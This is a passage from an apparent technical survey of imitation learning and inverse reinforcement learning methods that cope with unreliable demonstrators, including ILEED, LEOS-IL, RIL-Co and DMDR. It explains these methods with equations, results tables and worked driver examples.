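Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises IRLEED's likelihood, but that other values of θ do too. They give no guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward, or even a better estimate of it than maximum-entropy IRL. Their only evidence about rewards comes from the grid worlds, where the model was correct.

Kim and colleagues are sceptical of the general approach, arguing that maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it is optimal. They also prove that maximum-entropy IRL with a separate, fixed β for each demonstrator can remain wrong by a constant amount, even when some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. This shows that knowing how noisy each demonstrator is may not be enough, though the proof doesn't cover IRLEED, which fits each β and adds a bias.

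### Estimating the share of good actions

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe each demonstrator by a single number $\alpha_i$, the share of that person's recorded actions that come from the optimal policy. The rest come from one suboptimal policy that all demonstrators share. Their method, LEOS-IL, learns a score for how likely each action is to be optimal, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses a transformed version of that score as its reward. The transformed score isn't an estimate of the true reward, and they show that maximising it recovers the optimal policy only under extra conditions.

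A learner can estimate reliability by comparing demonstrators. If skilled demonstrators take an action more often than unskilled ones, the action is probably good. LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict who took each recorded action, then uses the current reliability estimates $\alpha_i$ to convert the predictions into optimality scores. It then sets each $\alpha_i$ to the share of that person's actions that score above one half, and repeats.

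This loop can fail in two ways. Sometimes all the $\alpha_i$ collapse to nearly the same value, and the method restarts from new random values. The estimates can also swap good and bad, much like the wrong peak in the ten-driver example. The record alone isn't enough to detect this, because swapping the two policies and replacing each $\alpha_i$ by $1-\alpha_i$ fits the data equally well. LEOS-IL therefore relies on an expert to check a few actions. The main experiments used five checked actions, but one worked about as well.

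In simulated control tasks with six demonstrators whose true $\alpha_i$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL earned at least twice the return of ILEED and the other methods that had no quality labels. On the Ant task, for example, it scored 6,085 and ILEED scored 1,428. Its estimates of $\alpha_i$ were off by less than 0.004. When all the true values lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to between 0.03 and 0.13, which can be as large as the values themselves. The final policies were still good because LEOS-IL corrected many of the scores during later training. However, that stage keeps a fixed fraction of the actions, chosen by highest score, and Pan and colleagues set the fraction to the true share of optimal actions, which a user with real data wouldn't know. They did not compare LEOS-IL with VILD or IRLEED.

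## What if an expert is reliable in some situations and not in others?

A single reliability score per demonstrator fails when people have different strengths. Suppose driver A knows the old town and driver B knows the motorways. Both pass the same two junctions equally often, one in the old town and one on the motorway. Each driver takes the better of two roads nine times in ten at the familiar junction and chooses at random at the other.

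Each driver takes the better road 70% of the time overall, and behavioural cloning on the pooled record takes it 70% of the time at each junction. A learner could instead assume that each driver follows the good policy with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random. The best fit then treats one driver as following the good policy at both junctions and the other as always choosing at random. The resulting policy takes the better road 90% of the time at one junction and chooses at random at the other. Swapping the drivers' roles fits equally well. A learner that estimates reliability separately for each driver at each junction can reach 90% at both.

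### ILEED: matching skills to situations

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate how reliable each demonstrator is in each state. Their method, ILEED, is the predecessor of IRLEED, but it clones behaviour and does not infer a reward.

A separate number for every combination would need a great deal of data. ILEED therefore gives each state a short list of numbers $x(s)$, the skills it requires, and each demonstrator a list $y_i$ of the same length, the skills that person has. The demonstrator's expertise in a state is

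$$\rho_i(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x(s)\cdot y_i}},$$

which is close to 1 when the skills match the requirements and close to 0 when they don't. A neural network computes $x(s)$ from the state. Nobody tells the learner what the skills are.

The demonstrator follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise picks one of the $|A|$ actions at random. This gives the likelihood

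$$\prod_i\prod_t\Big[\rho_i(s_{it})\,\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it}) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s_{it})}{|A|}\Big],$$

where π is the learner's estimate of the optimal policy. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, ILEED instead widens the spread of the optimal policy as expertise falls.

The learner adjusts the policy, the network and the skill lists together to maximise this likelihood. If a demonstrator often takes actions that are unlikely under the current policy, their estimated expertise falls in all states that need the same skills, and their other actions in those states lose influence. With every $\rho_i(s)$ fixed at 1, the method reduces to behavioural cloning.

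Beliaev and colleagues work through a case of two demonstrators with opposite strengths. It has three states, three actions and two skills:

| State | Skills required | Optimal policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
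| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

ILEED can fit this record exactly with $y_1 = (50, -1.79)$ and $y_2 = (-1.79, 50)$. Only the second skill counts in state 3, so demonstrator 1's expertise there is $1/(1+e^{1.79}) = 1/7$. The model predicts that they take the third action with probability $\tfrac17(0.8) + \tfrac67\big(\tfrac13\big) = 0.4$, which matches the table. The average log-likelihood per action is −0.807 for ILEED and −0.865 for the cloned policy, so maximum likelihood favours the correct answer.

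The model allows a surplus of one skill to make up for the lack of another. State 2 requires both skills, and demonstrator 1 has only one of them, but the two contributions add up to 50 − 1.79 = 48.21, which gives an expertise of almost exactly 1. That value happens to be right here, but the model could also rate a superb motorway driver as fully expert at a junction that also requires knowledge of the old town.

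### ILEED's results

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED in 23 settings, on four small grid-world puzzles from a collection called MiniGrid and on a robot arm. They report that it outperformed competing methods in 21 of them, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. However, it only tied with the best rival in eight of those 21, and it scored below a rival in the other two.

These results are also weak evidence for expertise that varies by situation. Three of the four experiments gave each demonstrator a single expertise value for all states, because letting the value vary by state did not improve performance.

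In the MiniGrid tests, ten simulated demonstrators followed a trained policy with different probabilities and otherwise acted at random. ILEED's advantage was largest in a puzzle where the agent has to avoid obstacles. When only one of the ten was competent, ILEED scored 0.91 and cloning 0.18. But ILEED also scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten followed the trained policy 99% of the time. Differences in skill can't explain that gap, since the demonstrators were equally good. More likely, ILEED did better because its model allows for occasional random actions, whereas cloning is trained to reproduce them.

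The robot arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" human operators supplied the demonstrations. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. Surprisingly, the advantage was larger when the operators came from the same quality group (about 7 percentage points) than when the groups were mixed (about 3). With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so these differences are uncertain.

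In the chess test, ILEED learned from endgames containing only kings and pawns, without knowing the rules of chess. Beliaev and colleagues divided the players into five groups by rating. The estimated expertise rose from each group to the next, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9328 and 0.9329 for the strongest two. The learned policy was poor, losing the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

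Only the last experiment used expertise that varies by state. An agent had to pass through three MiniGrid puzzles in a row, and each of three demonstrators was an expert in one of them. In the other two puzzles, they followed the trained policy only some of the time. The table compares the full method with versions that leave out either the states or the demonstrators' identities:

| Good actions outside the speciality | Full ILEED | One expertise value per demonstrator | No identities | Cloning | Best demonstrator |
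|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

When the demonstrators are highly specialised, the learner needs both kinds of information. The full version of ILEED beats the best demonstrator by combining the demonstrators' strengths, which neither partial version does. This advantage disappears as the demonstrators become good at everything. At 50%, the best demonstrator scored 0.90 and ILEED scored 0.86.

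The simulated demonstrators chose at random outside their speciality, as the model assumes. Beliaev and colleagues did not compare the estimated expertise with the true values in this experiment. They warn that the skill requirements are hard to learn if the demonstrators leave parts of the environment unexplored. Pan and colleagues add that real people's errors usually have a pattern. For example, a driver might always take the same wrong exit.

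### A separate β for each state

The same idea can go into a method that does infer a reward. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, starts from maximum-entropy IRL and replaces the constant β with a function of the state. Both the reward and β are weighted sums of the state's features:

$$R(s) = \theta\cdot f(s), \qquad \beta_i(s) = b_i\cdot f(s).$$

All demonstrators share the reward weights θ, and each has personal weights $b_i$ for β. The probability of a trajectory τ becomes

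$$P(\tau\mid\theta,b_i) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta,b_i)}\exp\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau}\beta_i(s)\,R(s)\Big).$$

The gradient for θ still compares observed feature totals with expected ones, but it weights each state's features by the demonstrator's β in that state:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln P = \sum_{s\in\tau}\beta_i(s) f(s) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in\tau}\beta_i(s) f(s)\Big].$$

The normalising constant $Z$ now depends on the demonstrator, so the learner has to compute these expectations separately for each person.

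With only one demonstrator, this model can't separate reward from reliability, because the likelihood depends on them only through the product $\beta(s)R(s)$. Exchanging θ and $b$ leaves it unchanged. Lerner points out this redundancy and relies on several people sharing a reward to remove it. But several people aren't enough if every state has its own weight, because doubling one state's reward and halving everyone's β there leaves the likelihood unchanged.

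The formula also fails to describe a driver who is confused at a particular junction. Every route that passes through the junction contains the same term for it, so the term cancels when the driver chooses what to do next. Suppose β is 0 at the junction and 1 everywhere else, and the ring road is better by 2 minutes. The model still predicts that the driver takes the ring road 88.1% of the time. A low β at the junction only makes the driver care less about passing through it. To model confusion there, the learner would have to apply $\beta_i(s)$ to the long-run values instead:

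$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto e^{\beta_i(s)\,Q^*(s,a)}.$$

Lerner's evidence is very limited. In a grid world, the method recovered the reward weights (0, 1) and β weights (1, 100) of a simulated agent that followed the model. Exchanging the two vectors would not change the likelihood, so the result probably depended on which candidate values Lerner allowed. Lerner also planned to test the method on recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game, but did not do so.

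### LEOS-IL: scoring an action by who takes it

In LEOS-IL, a demonstrator's share $\alpha_i$ of good actions is the same everywhere, so the situation enters only through each action's score, $q(s,a)$. Pan and colleagues calculate this score, the probability that the action came from the optimal policy, as if good and bad actions were equally common. If demonstrator $i$ contributed a share $n_i$ of the record, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this person took the action:

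$$P(i\mid s,a) = \frac{n_i\,[\alpha_i\,q + (1-\alpha_i)(1-q)]}{\sum_j n_j\,[\alpha_j\,q + (1-\alpha_j)(1-q)]}.$$

A neural network outputs $q$, and the formula converts $q$ into a prediction of who took the action. The record includes who actually took it, so the network can learn without quality labels.

For example, suppose two drivers contribute equally and have shares of 0.9 and 0.3. If the formula attributes a road to the better driver with probability 0.75, the road's score is 1. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a probability of 0.125 gives a score of 0.

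The learner starts from random shares between 0.1 and 0.9, then alternates between training the network and updating the shares from the actions that score above one half. If the shares become equal, $q$ cancels out of the formula and identities no longer provide information about quality. LEOS-IL therefore restarts whenever the variance of the estimated shares is below 0.0005.

One start was always enough when the true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the average number of starts was between 2.8 and 9.8, depending on the task. The rule's threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.022, and the true shares in that harder test have a standard deviation of 0.034. If the demonstrators were slightly more alike, the rule would reject even correct estimates.

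### LEOS-IL's estimates and refinement

In the test with a wide range of skill, where the estimated shares were almost exact, at least 99.8% of the actions that LEOS-IL labelled good really were good. The labels were much less reliable when every demonstrator was poor. Precision in the table is the percentage of actions labelled good that really came from the optimal policy:

| Task, all demonstrators poor | Average error in the estimated shares | Precision before refinement | Precision after refinement |
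|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.097 | 51.8% | 98.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.037 | 73.7% | 99.9% |
| Swimmer | 0.028 | 78.8% | 87.9% |
| Walker2d | 0.134 | 43.0% | 92.4% |

The method overestimated every demonstrator's share by almost the same amount, so it still ranked them correctly. On Ant, for instance, it estimated 0.148 for the worst demonstrator, whose actual share was 0.05, and 0.246 for the best, whose actual share was 0.15.

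The assumption that good and bad actions are equally common probably contributes to this. If the optimal policy produces an action twice as often as the bad policy does, the action scores 0.67 and counts as good. But if only a tenth of actions are good, the true probability that this one is good is 0.18.

After LEOS-IL has scored the recorded actions, refinement begins with a reinforcement learning algorithm training a policy to earn high scores. This takes the policy into states that the demonstrators never visited. LEOS-IL then retrains the scoring network with the policy's own actions as examples of bad behaviour. It also relabels the recorded actions, again selecting the highest-scoring ones as the new good examples. On Ant with poor demonstrators, leaving out this relabelling lowered the final return from 5,932 to 3,316.

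As the policy improves, it becomes wrong to treat its actions as bad. LEOS-IL therefore stops relabelling once fewer than 30 labels change in each of five consecutive rounds. Without this rule, the return on Ant fell to 1,018.

Part of the gain in precision comes from giving LEOS-IL the true share of optimal actions. Before refinement, it labelled about 5,900 actions on Ant as good, but only 3,000 were. During refinement it selected exactly 3,000, and a shorter list would probably have been more precise even with the original scores. Selecting twice the correct number reduced the return to 1,756, but selecting half made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer when the true share is unknown.

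LEOS-IL can also go wrong in the example of drivers A and B. If the random start gives A the higher share, actions more typical of A get high scores. In the old town, this favours the better road, but at the motorway junction it favours the worse one, which A takes half the time and B only one time in ten. With these labels, A's share becomes 70% and B's 30%, so the next round produces the same labels.

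These shares differ enough to pass the restart rule. Reversing every label wouldn't help either, since it would correct the labels at the motorway junction but make those in the old town wrong. Pan and colleagues did not test such a case. Their simulated demonstrators all mixed the same good policy and the same bad policy, in different proportions.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Reliability can also change over time, as it does for a driver who has just moved to the city. Lerner notes that treating a person's trips as independent may be wrong if the person improves while the researchers are collecting data.

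Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards*, studied 244 university students using software that teaches probability. For most problems, the students chose whether to work alone, work with the software or read a worked example. Their method splits each student's record into stretches with different strategies and gives better decisions more weight. It predicted later students' choices more accurately than seven rival methods. However, the weights come from an outside measure of quality, such as test results, so the method doesn't have to infer reliability from behaviour.

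Another approach uses an expert's improvement as evidence about the reward. If a driver tries the ring road once and then takes it more and more often, the first trip probably went well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), an observer sees a series of policies from a learning agent and looks for a reward that explains each update.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer the reward of an agent that is still learning when the observer sees only its actions. They group consecutive trajectories into bundles, clone one policy from each bundle, and train a reward network to explain the changes from one policy to the next. Larger bundles reduce sampling error but mix policies from different stages of learning. The method also assumes that the agent improves by small gradient steps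 of a known size, which is reasonable for some software agents but hard to justify for people.

### Bounds for inferring a learner's preferences

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers what an observer can infer about the reward without knowing the learner's update rule. The learner acts, sees the resulting reward and gradually improves. The observer sees only the states and actions, and has to estimate the reward after every step. The paper contains proofs and no experiments.

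One of their assumptions is that the learner has no regret in the long run. Regret is the total reward from always taking the best action, minus the total reward the learner collects. After $T$ steps, regret must be at most $f(T)$, where $f$ grows more slowly than $T$. With $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, for example, a driver could lose at most 100 units of reward over 10,000 trips, an average of 0.01 per trip.

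For a single repeated decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can find a good action by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. The observer's loss on each trip then equals the learner's loss on the previous trip, and the loss from the first guess is at most 1, so the observer's total loss is at most $1 + f(T)$. For several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues copy the latest action in each state and give a bound of $|S| + f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, but they support it with only a brief argument.

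The reward function this strategy produces gives 1 to the latest action and 0 to everything else, so it contains no more information than a copied policy.

No observer can guarantee much more under this assumption. Suppose a driver takes the ring road on every trip from the start. The driver has no regret whether the ring road is worth 1 and the centre 0, or both are worth 0.5. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so for at least one of these rewards the average error must be 0.25 or more per trip, however long the record becomes.

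A learner who keeps making mistakes reveals more about the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues alternatively assume that the learner follows the Boltzmann model with a known, fixed β, applied to the learner's current estimate of the reward. That estimate may start out wrong, but its total error over $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$. Under this assumption, the learner keeps trying every action, and the frequency of each action shows how much worse it is than the best one. The observer takes the share of past trips on each road and solves the Boltzmann formula for the reward.

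For instance, a new driver might choose between two roads at random for the first 20 trips and then take the better one 90% of the time. With β = 1, the true reward gap between the roads is 2.20. The gap estimated from the expected share of trips on each road is 1.52 after 100 trips, 2.11 after 1,000 and 2.19 after 10,000. More data eventually corrects the error here, but it wouldn't help if a fixed proportion of drivers were permanently bad. Averaging over all trips still gives the first ones as much weight as the latest. An observer who could tell when the driver had stopped guessing would discard the first 20 trips and converge faster.

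Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in any action's reward at step $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2|A|(T-1)/\delta\big)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets covers chance variation in the learner's choices, and the second covers the learner's mistakes about the reward. If $f$ grows like $\sqrt{t}$ and $\kappa_t$ does not shrink, the total error over $T$ steps grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$. A similar result holds for several states, with less weight on states the learner rarely visits.

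The factor $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or under the true reward. It is at most 0.1 for a driver who takes the better road 90% of the time and at most 0.01 for one who takes it 99% of the time, so the guarantee weakens as the learner improves. The guarantee is also loose, since in the example the first term alone allows an error of about 1 after 10,000 trips with δ = 0.05. It applies only once the learner has tried every action, which could take a long time if there are many actions.

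Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether an observer can identify the best action, or predict the learner's eventual policy, with a total error of order $\sqrt{T}$ that doesn't depend on the rarest action. Their bound on the reward error implies a weaker guarantee for the best action, because if every reward estimate is off by at most some amount, an observer who picks the action with the highest estimate loses at most twice that much reward.

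## Can bad demonstrations be tolerated without estimating reliability?

A learner can limit the damage from bad demonstrations without modelling who is trustworthy, but it needs some other assumption, such as a known number of good demonstrations or a majority of good behaviour. Several methods that take this approach learn a policy but not a reward.

### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

Hussein, Crowe and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to $M$, the number of demonstrations the user is prepared to trust. The method then solves

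$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\pi}\;\sum_d w_d \sum_s \tilde p_d(s)\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\tilde p_d(s)$ is the share of demonstration $d$ spent in state $s$, and $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice there. The policy must also match the average features of the weighted demonstrations.

The inner maximisation resembles maximum-entropy IRL, but it takes the distribution of states from the recorded data, so it needs no simulator and produces a policy instead of a reward. The outer minimisation chooses the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the policy more random, so the minimisation gives it less weight.

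As in maximum-entropy IRL, the most random policy that matches the features is also the one that best predicts the recorded actions. The problem is therefore equivalent to

$$\max_{w,\nu}\;\sum_d w_d\,\ell_d(\nu),$$

where ν contains the policy's parameters and $\ell_d$ is the average log-probability of the actions in demonstration $d$. For any given policy, the best choice is a weight of 1 for the $M$ demonstrations it predicts best and 0 for the rest. In other words, the method searches for the $M$ demonstrations that a single policy can predict most easily.

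In the ten-driver example with $M = 9$, leaving out the one bad driver gives an entropy of 0.33, and leaving out a good driver gives 0.50. The method therefore drops the bad driver and learns to take the better road 90% of the time, which is the correct rate.

The result depends heavily on $M$. If four of the ten drivers never take the better road, the method still selects the six good drivers when $M = 6$. But when $M = 4$, it selects the four bad ones, because their choices never vary and so have zero entropy. When $M = 7$, it must include at least one bad driver. Hussein and colleagues assume that the user knows $M$.

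Random behaviour raises the entropy even when it is common, so it is easier to exclude than a consistent mistake. In a small grid world, the method gave zero weight to three random demonstrations and kept the two correct ones. Hussein and colleagues focused mainly on consistent mistakes, which they say robust Bayesian IRL cannot handle.

In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a two-link arm. Each test used six demonstrations, and they created the bad ones by changing the expert's actions. When all six were correct, the method did worse than three learners that could practise in a simulator for 1.5 million steps. When two were bad, it gave those two zero weight and performed as well as before, while the other learners got worse.

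Hussein and colleagues also recorded three people making tea, 12 times each. They counted a demonstration as bad if it left out an ingredient. With only correct demonstrations, both their method and ordinary behavioural cloning chose the right actions 100% of the time. As they added bad demonstrations, cloning became less accurate, while their method held steady until the bad ones outnumbered the good. A YuMi robot then made tea by following the learned policy. In *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, Hussein and Begum applied a similar entropy test to videos of tea-making and salad preparation, and could detect incorrect videos even when they made up 40% of the set.

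### Weighting the entropy instead of the demonstrations

*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) has a similar name but solves a different problem. It learns a weight $\mu(s)$ on the entropy bonus in each state, together with the reward. The resulting soft policy has a separate β of $1/\mu(s)$ for each state, applied to long-run values, so unlike Lerner's formula it can represent a driver who is confused at one junction.

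The model would also predict, oddly, that drivers make detours to reach the junctions where they choose most randomly. It adds a bonus of $\mu(s)$ times the entropy of the choice, so a junction with two equally good roads is worth $\mu(s)\ln 2$ more than either road. With μ = 10 and values in minutes, the difference is 6.9 minutes.

Bui and colleagues tested the method on 1,832 taxi trips in Borlänge, Sweden, training it on 80% of them. The share of each test route predicted correctly was 89.3%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The share of trips with at least 90% of the route predicted correctly was 67.1%, compared with 63.5%.

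Another test gives some evidence about the reward itself. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run, then had to run with two legs disabled, using a policy retrained on the learned reward and entropy weights. Adding the entropy weights to an existing adversarial IRL method raised the average return from 112 to 298. In a similar test with a maze whose wall moved, the two versions scored almost the same (−8.87 and −8.82).

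The method doesn't help with a mixture of good and bad drivers, because all drivers share the same $\mu(s)$. In the two-road record, it can only fit the pooled share of 81%, so the ratio of the gap to $\mu$ is still 1.45. Bui and colleagues leave separate weights for different experts to future work.

### Symmetric losses and the need for a majority

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated state–action pairs from the learner's own, and rewards the learner when the classifier labels its pairs as demonstrated. If the demonstrations mix good and bad behaviour, a successful learner reproduces the mixture.

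Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, change the classifier so that the learner can do better than the mixture of demonstrations. They assume that a share α of the recorded pairs comes from an expert policy and the rest from a non-expert one, and that the learner's behaviour is also a mixture of the two, with an expert share κ that grows during training. The classifier compares the recorded pairs with a second sample. A share λ of this sample is non-expert behaviour and the rest is the learner's own, so its expert share is $k = (1-\lambda)\kappa$.

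The classifier gives each pair a score $g$, which should be positive for recorded pairs and negative for the others. Its loss function must be symmetric, meaning that $\ell(g)+\ell(-g)$ equals a constant $c$ for every score. One example is $\ell(g) = 1/(1+e^g)$, with $c = 1$. Let $A$ be the average of $\ell(g)$ over expert pairs and $B$ its average over non-expert pairs. The classifier's total loss is then

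$$\tfrac12\big[\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B\big]+\tfrac12\big[c-kA-(1-k)B\big] = \tfrac12(\alpha-k)(A-B)+\tfrac{c}{2}.$$

A classifier trained on perfectly labelled expert and non-expert pairs would have a loss of $\tfrac12(A-B)+\tfrac{c}{2}$. If α is larger than $k$, the classifier that minimises this loss also minimises the loss the learner trains with. The learner can therefore train a classifier to recognise expert behaviour without knowing α or which recorded pairs are good.

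If α is smaller than $k$, the sign flips and the classifier learns to mark expert behaviour as bad. With λ = 0, as in GAIL, this happens once the learner's behaviour has a larger expert share than the record, which pulls the learner back to the average. Tangkaratt and colleagues set λ = 0.5, so $k$ is at most one half. α then stays above $k$ throughout training as long as most of the recorded behaviour is good.

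A larger λ does not remove the need for a majority of good pairs, even though λ = 0.8 satisfies the condition for any α above 0.2. The learner has no labelled non-expert pairs, so it has to guess which recorded pairs are bad. If it mistakes the good pairs for the bad ones, the second sample contains a share λ of expert behaviour, plus whatever the learner contributes. The reversed labels can then sustain themselves whenever α is below λ. Ruling this out would take a record that is more than 80% good at λ = 0.8, but only a simple majority at λ = 0.5.

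The full method, RIL-Co, makes these guesses with two classifiers, each trained on half of the record. Each classifier selects the worst-looking pairs in its half and passes them to the other as examples of bad behaviour. This exchange makes it harder for a classifier to reinforce its own mistakes. *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (2021) describes a simpler selection method within GAIL that keeps or drops each demonstration according to the classifier's current reward for it.

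RIL-Co trains its policy on a reward of $\ell(-g)$, which does not estimate the true reward. In the two-road example with the loss above, an unrestricted classifier would push this reward towards 1 for the better road and 0 for the worse one, whether competent drivers chose the better road 60% or 99% of the time.

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated robots, using demonstrations from six saved policies. The best policy supplied 10,000 expert state-action pairs, and the five less-trained ones supplied up to 7,500 non-expert pairs, so the non-expert share ranged from zero to 43%. RIL-Co outperformed the other methods at the three highest shares. GAIL tended to do better when all the data came from the expert, perhaps because RIL-Co still has to label some of the expert's actions as bad.

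VILD did poorly even at the lowest non-zero noise level, probably because a half-trained policy can repeat the same bad action without the random noise that VILD is designed to detect. When Tangkaratt and colleagues instead generated the bad data with Gaussian noise, VILD did much better, and RIL-Co matched it after 20 million steps of practice. Removing either the symmetric loss or the exchange between classifiers made RIL-Co worse. None of the tests had a majority of bad behaviour.

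### Repairing damaged recordings

Discarding a suspicious demonstration also discards any correct data in it. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) try to repair the demonstration instead, using a method called DMDR, in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*. They assume that the expert behaved well and that sensor or control system errors corrupted some of the recorded states and actions.

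DMDR first compresses the states and the actions with separate neural networks, then measures how isolated each state or action is from its nearest neighbours. It treats the less isolated half of the states and the less isolated half of the actions as clean. Next, it trains diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in small steps, on the state-action pairs in which both parts look clean. If only one part of a pair looks noisy, a diffusion model repairs it using the other part. Another network estimates how noisy that part is, so that the repair doesn't change it more than necessary. DMDR discards pairs in which both parts look noisy.

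The output is a cleaner record from which any imitation method can learn. Chen and colleagues mostly used behavioural cloning, which produces no reward. They added Gaussian noise to 20% of states and 20% of actions (40% for the robot hand):

| Task | Cloning from the noisy record | Cloning from the restored record |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm picks up an object | 44.4% success | 90.5% success |
| Robot arm pushes an object | 68.0% success | 79.6% success |
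| Robot hand rotates a block | 45.6% success | 51.7% success |
| Two-legged robot walks | return of 4,457 | return of 5,066 |

The repair doesn't account for all of this. On the picking task, generating new values from scratch, without using the noisy ones, gave almost the same success rate (89.9%). On the walking task, generating values from scratch gave a return of only 3,453, so the information left in the noisy values was useful there.

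DMDR's success rate depends heavily on how much of the data it treats as clean. On the picking task, success was 87.8% when it kept 60% of states and actions, 90.5% at 50%, and only 32.6% at 40%. Chen and colleagues interpret the peak at 50% as support for the assumption that at least half of the data is clean. But 80% of the states and actions were clean in this test, so an accurate filter should have been able to keep more than half. The peak more likely reflects a trade-off between this filter's mistakes and the amount of data left for training.

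DMDR also depends on noisy values looking unusual. When the corruption shifted values by a constant amount, DMDR raised success from 8.8% to 76.4% with Gaussian noise. With evenly spread noise centred on the true values, it did no better than plain cloning (72.0% against 74.8%), because the noisy values had as many close neighbours as the clean ones.

DMDR does not correct behaviour that is suboptimal but uncorrupted, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If a driver always takes the worse road, for example, ten identical trips would produce clean recordings, none isolated from the others, so DMDR would have no basis for changing them.

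### Experts in a different environment

In other work, "robust" means tolerant of differences between the expert's environment and the learner's. Suppose a driver always heads for a fast bridge, but the bridge is closed one day in ten and the driver has to go the long way round. The learner is in a city where the bridge never closes, and it sees only the places the driver passed through. If it matches how often the driver visited each place, it will choose the long way one day in ten.

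Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, analyse this problem for maximum-entropy IRL. They measure the mismatch $d$ as the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any state and action. The mismatch lowers the learner's return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d,$$

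where $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. In a small example much like the bridge, with rewards of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, a one-in-ten failure rate lowers the return from 9 to 7.2. The bound allows a loss of 18, ten times the actual one.

Their remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. The combined behaviour of learner and opponent must match the demonstrations. In their example, an opponent that takes control a tenth of the time accounts for all the detours, so the learner can always choose the bridge and the loss is removed completely.

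In five types of grid world, the ordinary learner's return fell as the mismatch grew, while the robust learner's stayed closer to the best possible. The main plots show the best of four settings for the opponent's strength, and a user would need the true reward to choose the setting in the same way. The robust learner was sometimes slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise, because it guarded against disturbances that did not occur.

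The analysis assumes that the expert and the learner share the true reward. If a single demonstrator pursues a different reward, the learner cannot use the opponent to detect this and adopts the demonstrator's goal.

With several demonstrators, the opponent can happen to help. In the two-road record, an opponent who takes control 10% of the time would choose the worse road, which would account for exactly the 10 bad trips. The learned policy would then take the better road 90% of the time, as competent drivers do. This works only because the bad drivers always make the worst possible choice.

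Now suppose a quarter of the trips in the three-road example come from drivers who always take the second-best road for its scenery. The opponent cannot account for these trips because it would choose the third road, which hardly anyone takes. Without the opponent, the learner estimates a gap of 0.19 between the first two roads instead of 1.

### Experts with false beliefs

The expert's own picture of the environment may also be wrong. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward $R$ together with the transition probabilities $\hat P$ that the expert seems to believe in. They maximise the average of

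$$\ln \hat\pi(a\mid s; R,\hat P) + \lambda \ln \hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

over the record. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs together predict the expert's actions. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what actually happened next. The designer chooses λ, which states in advance how accurate the expert's beliefs are likely to be.

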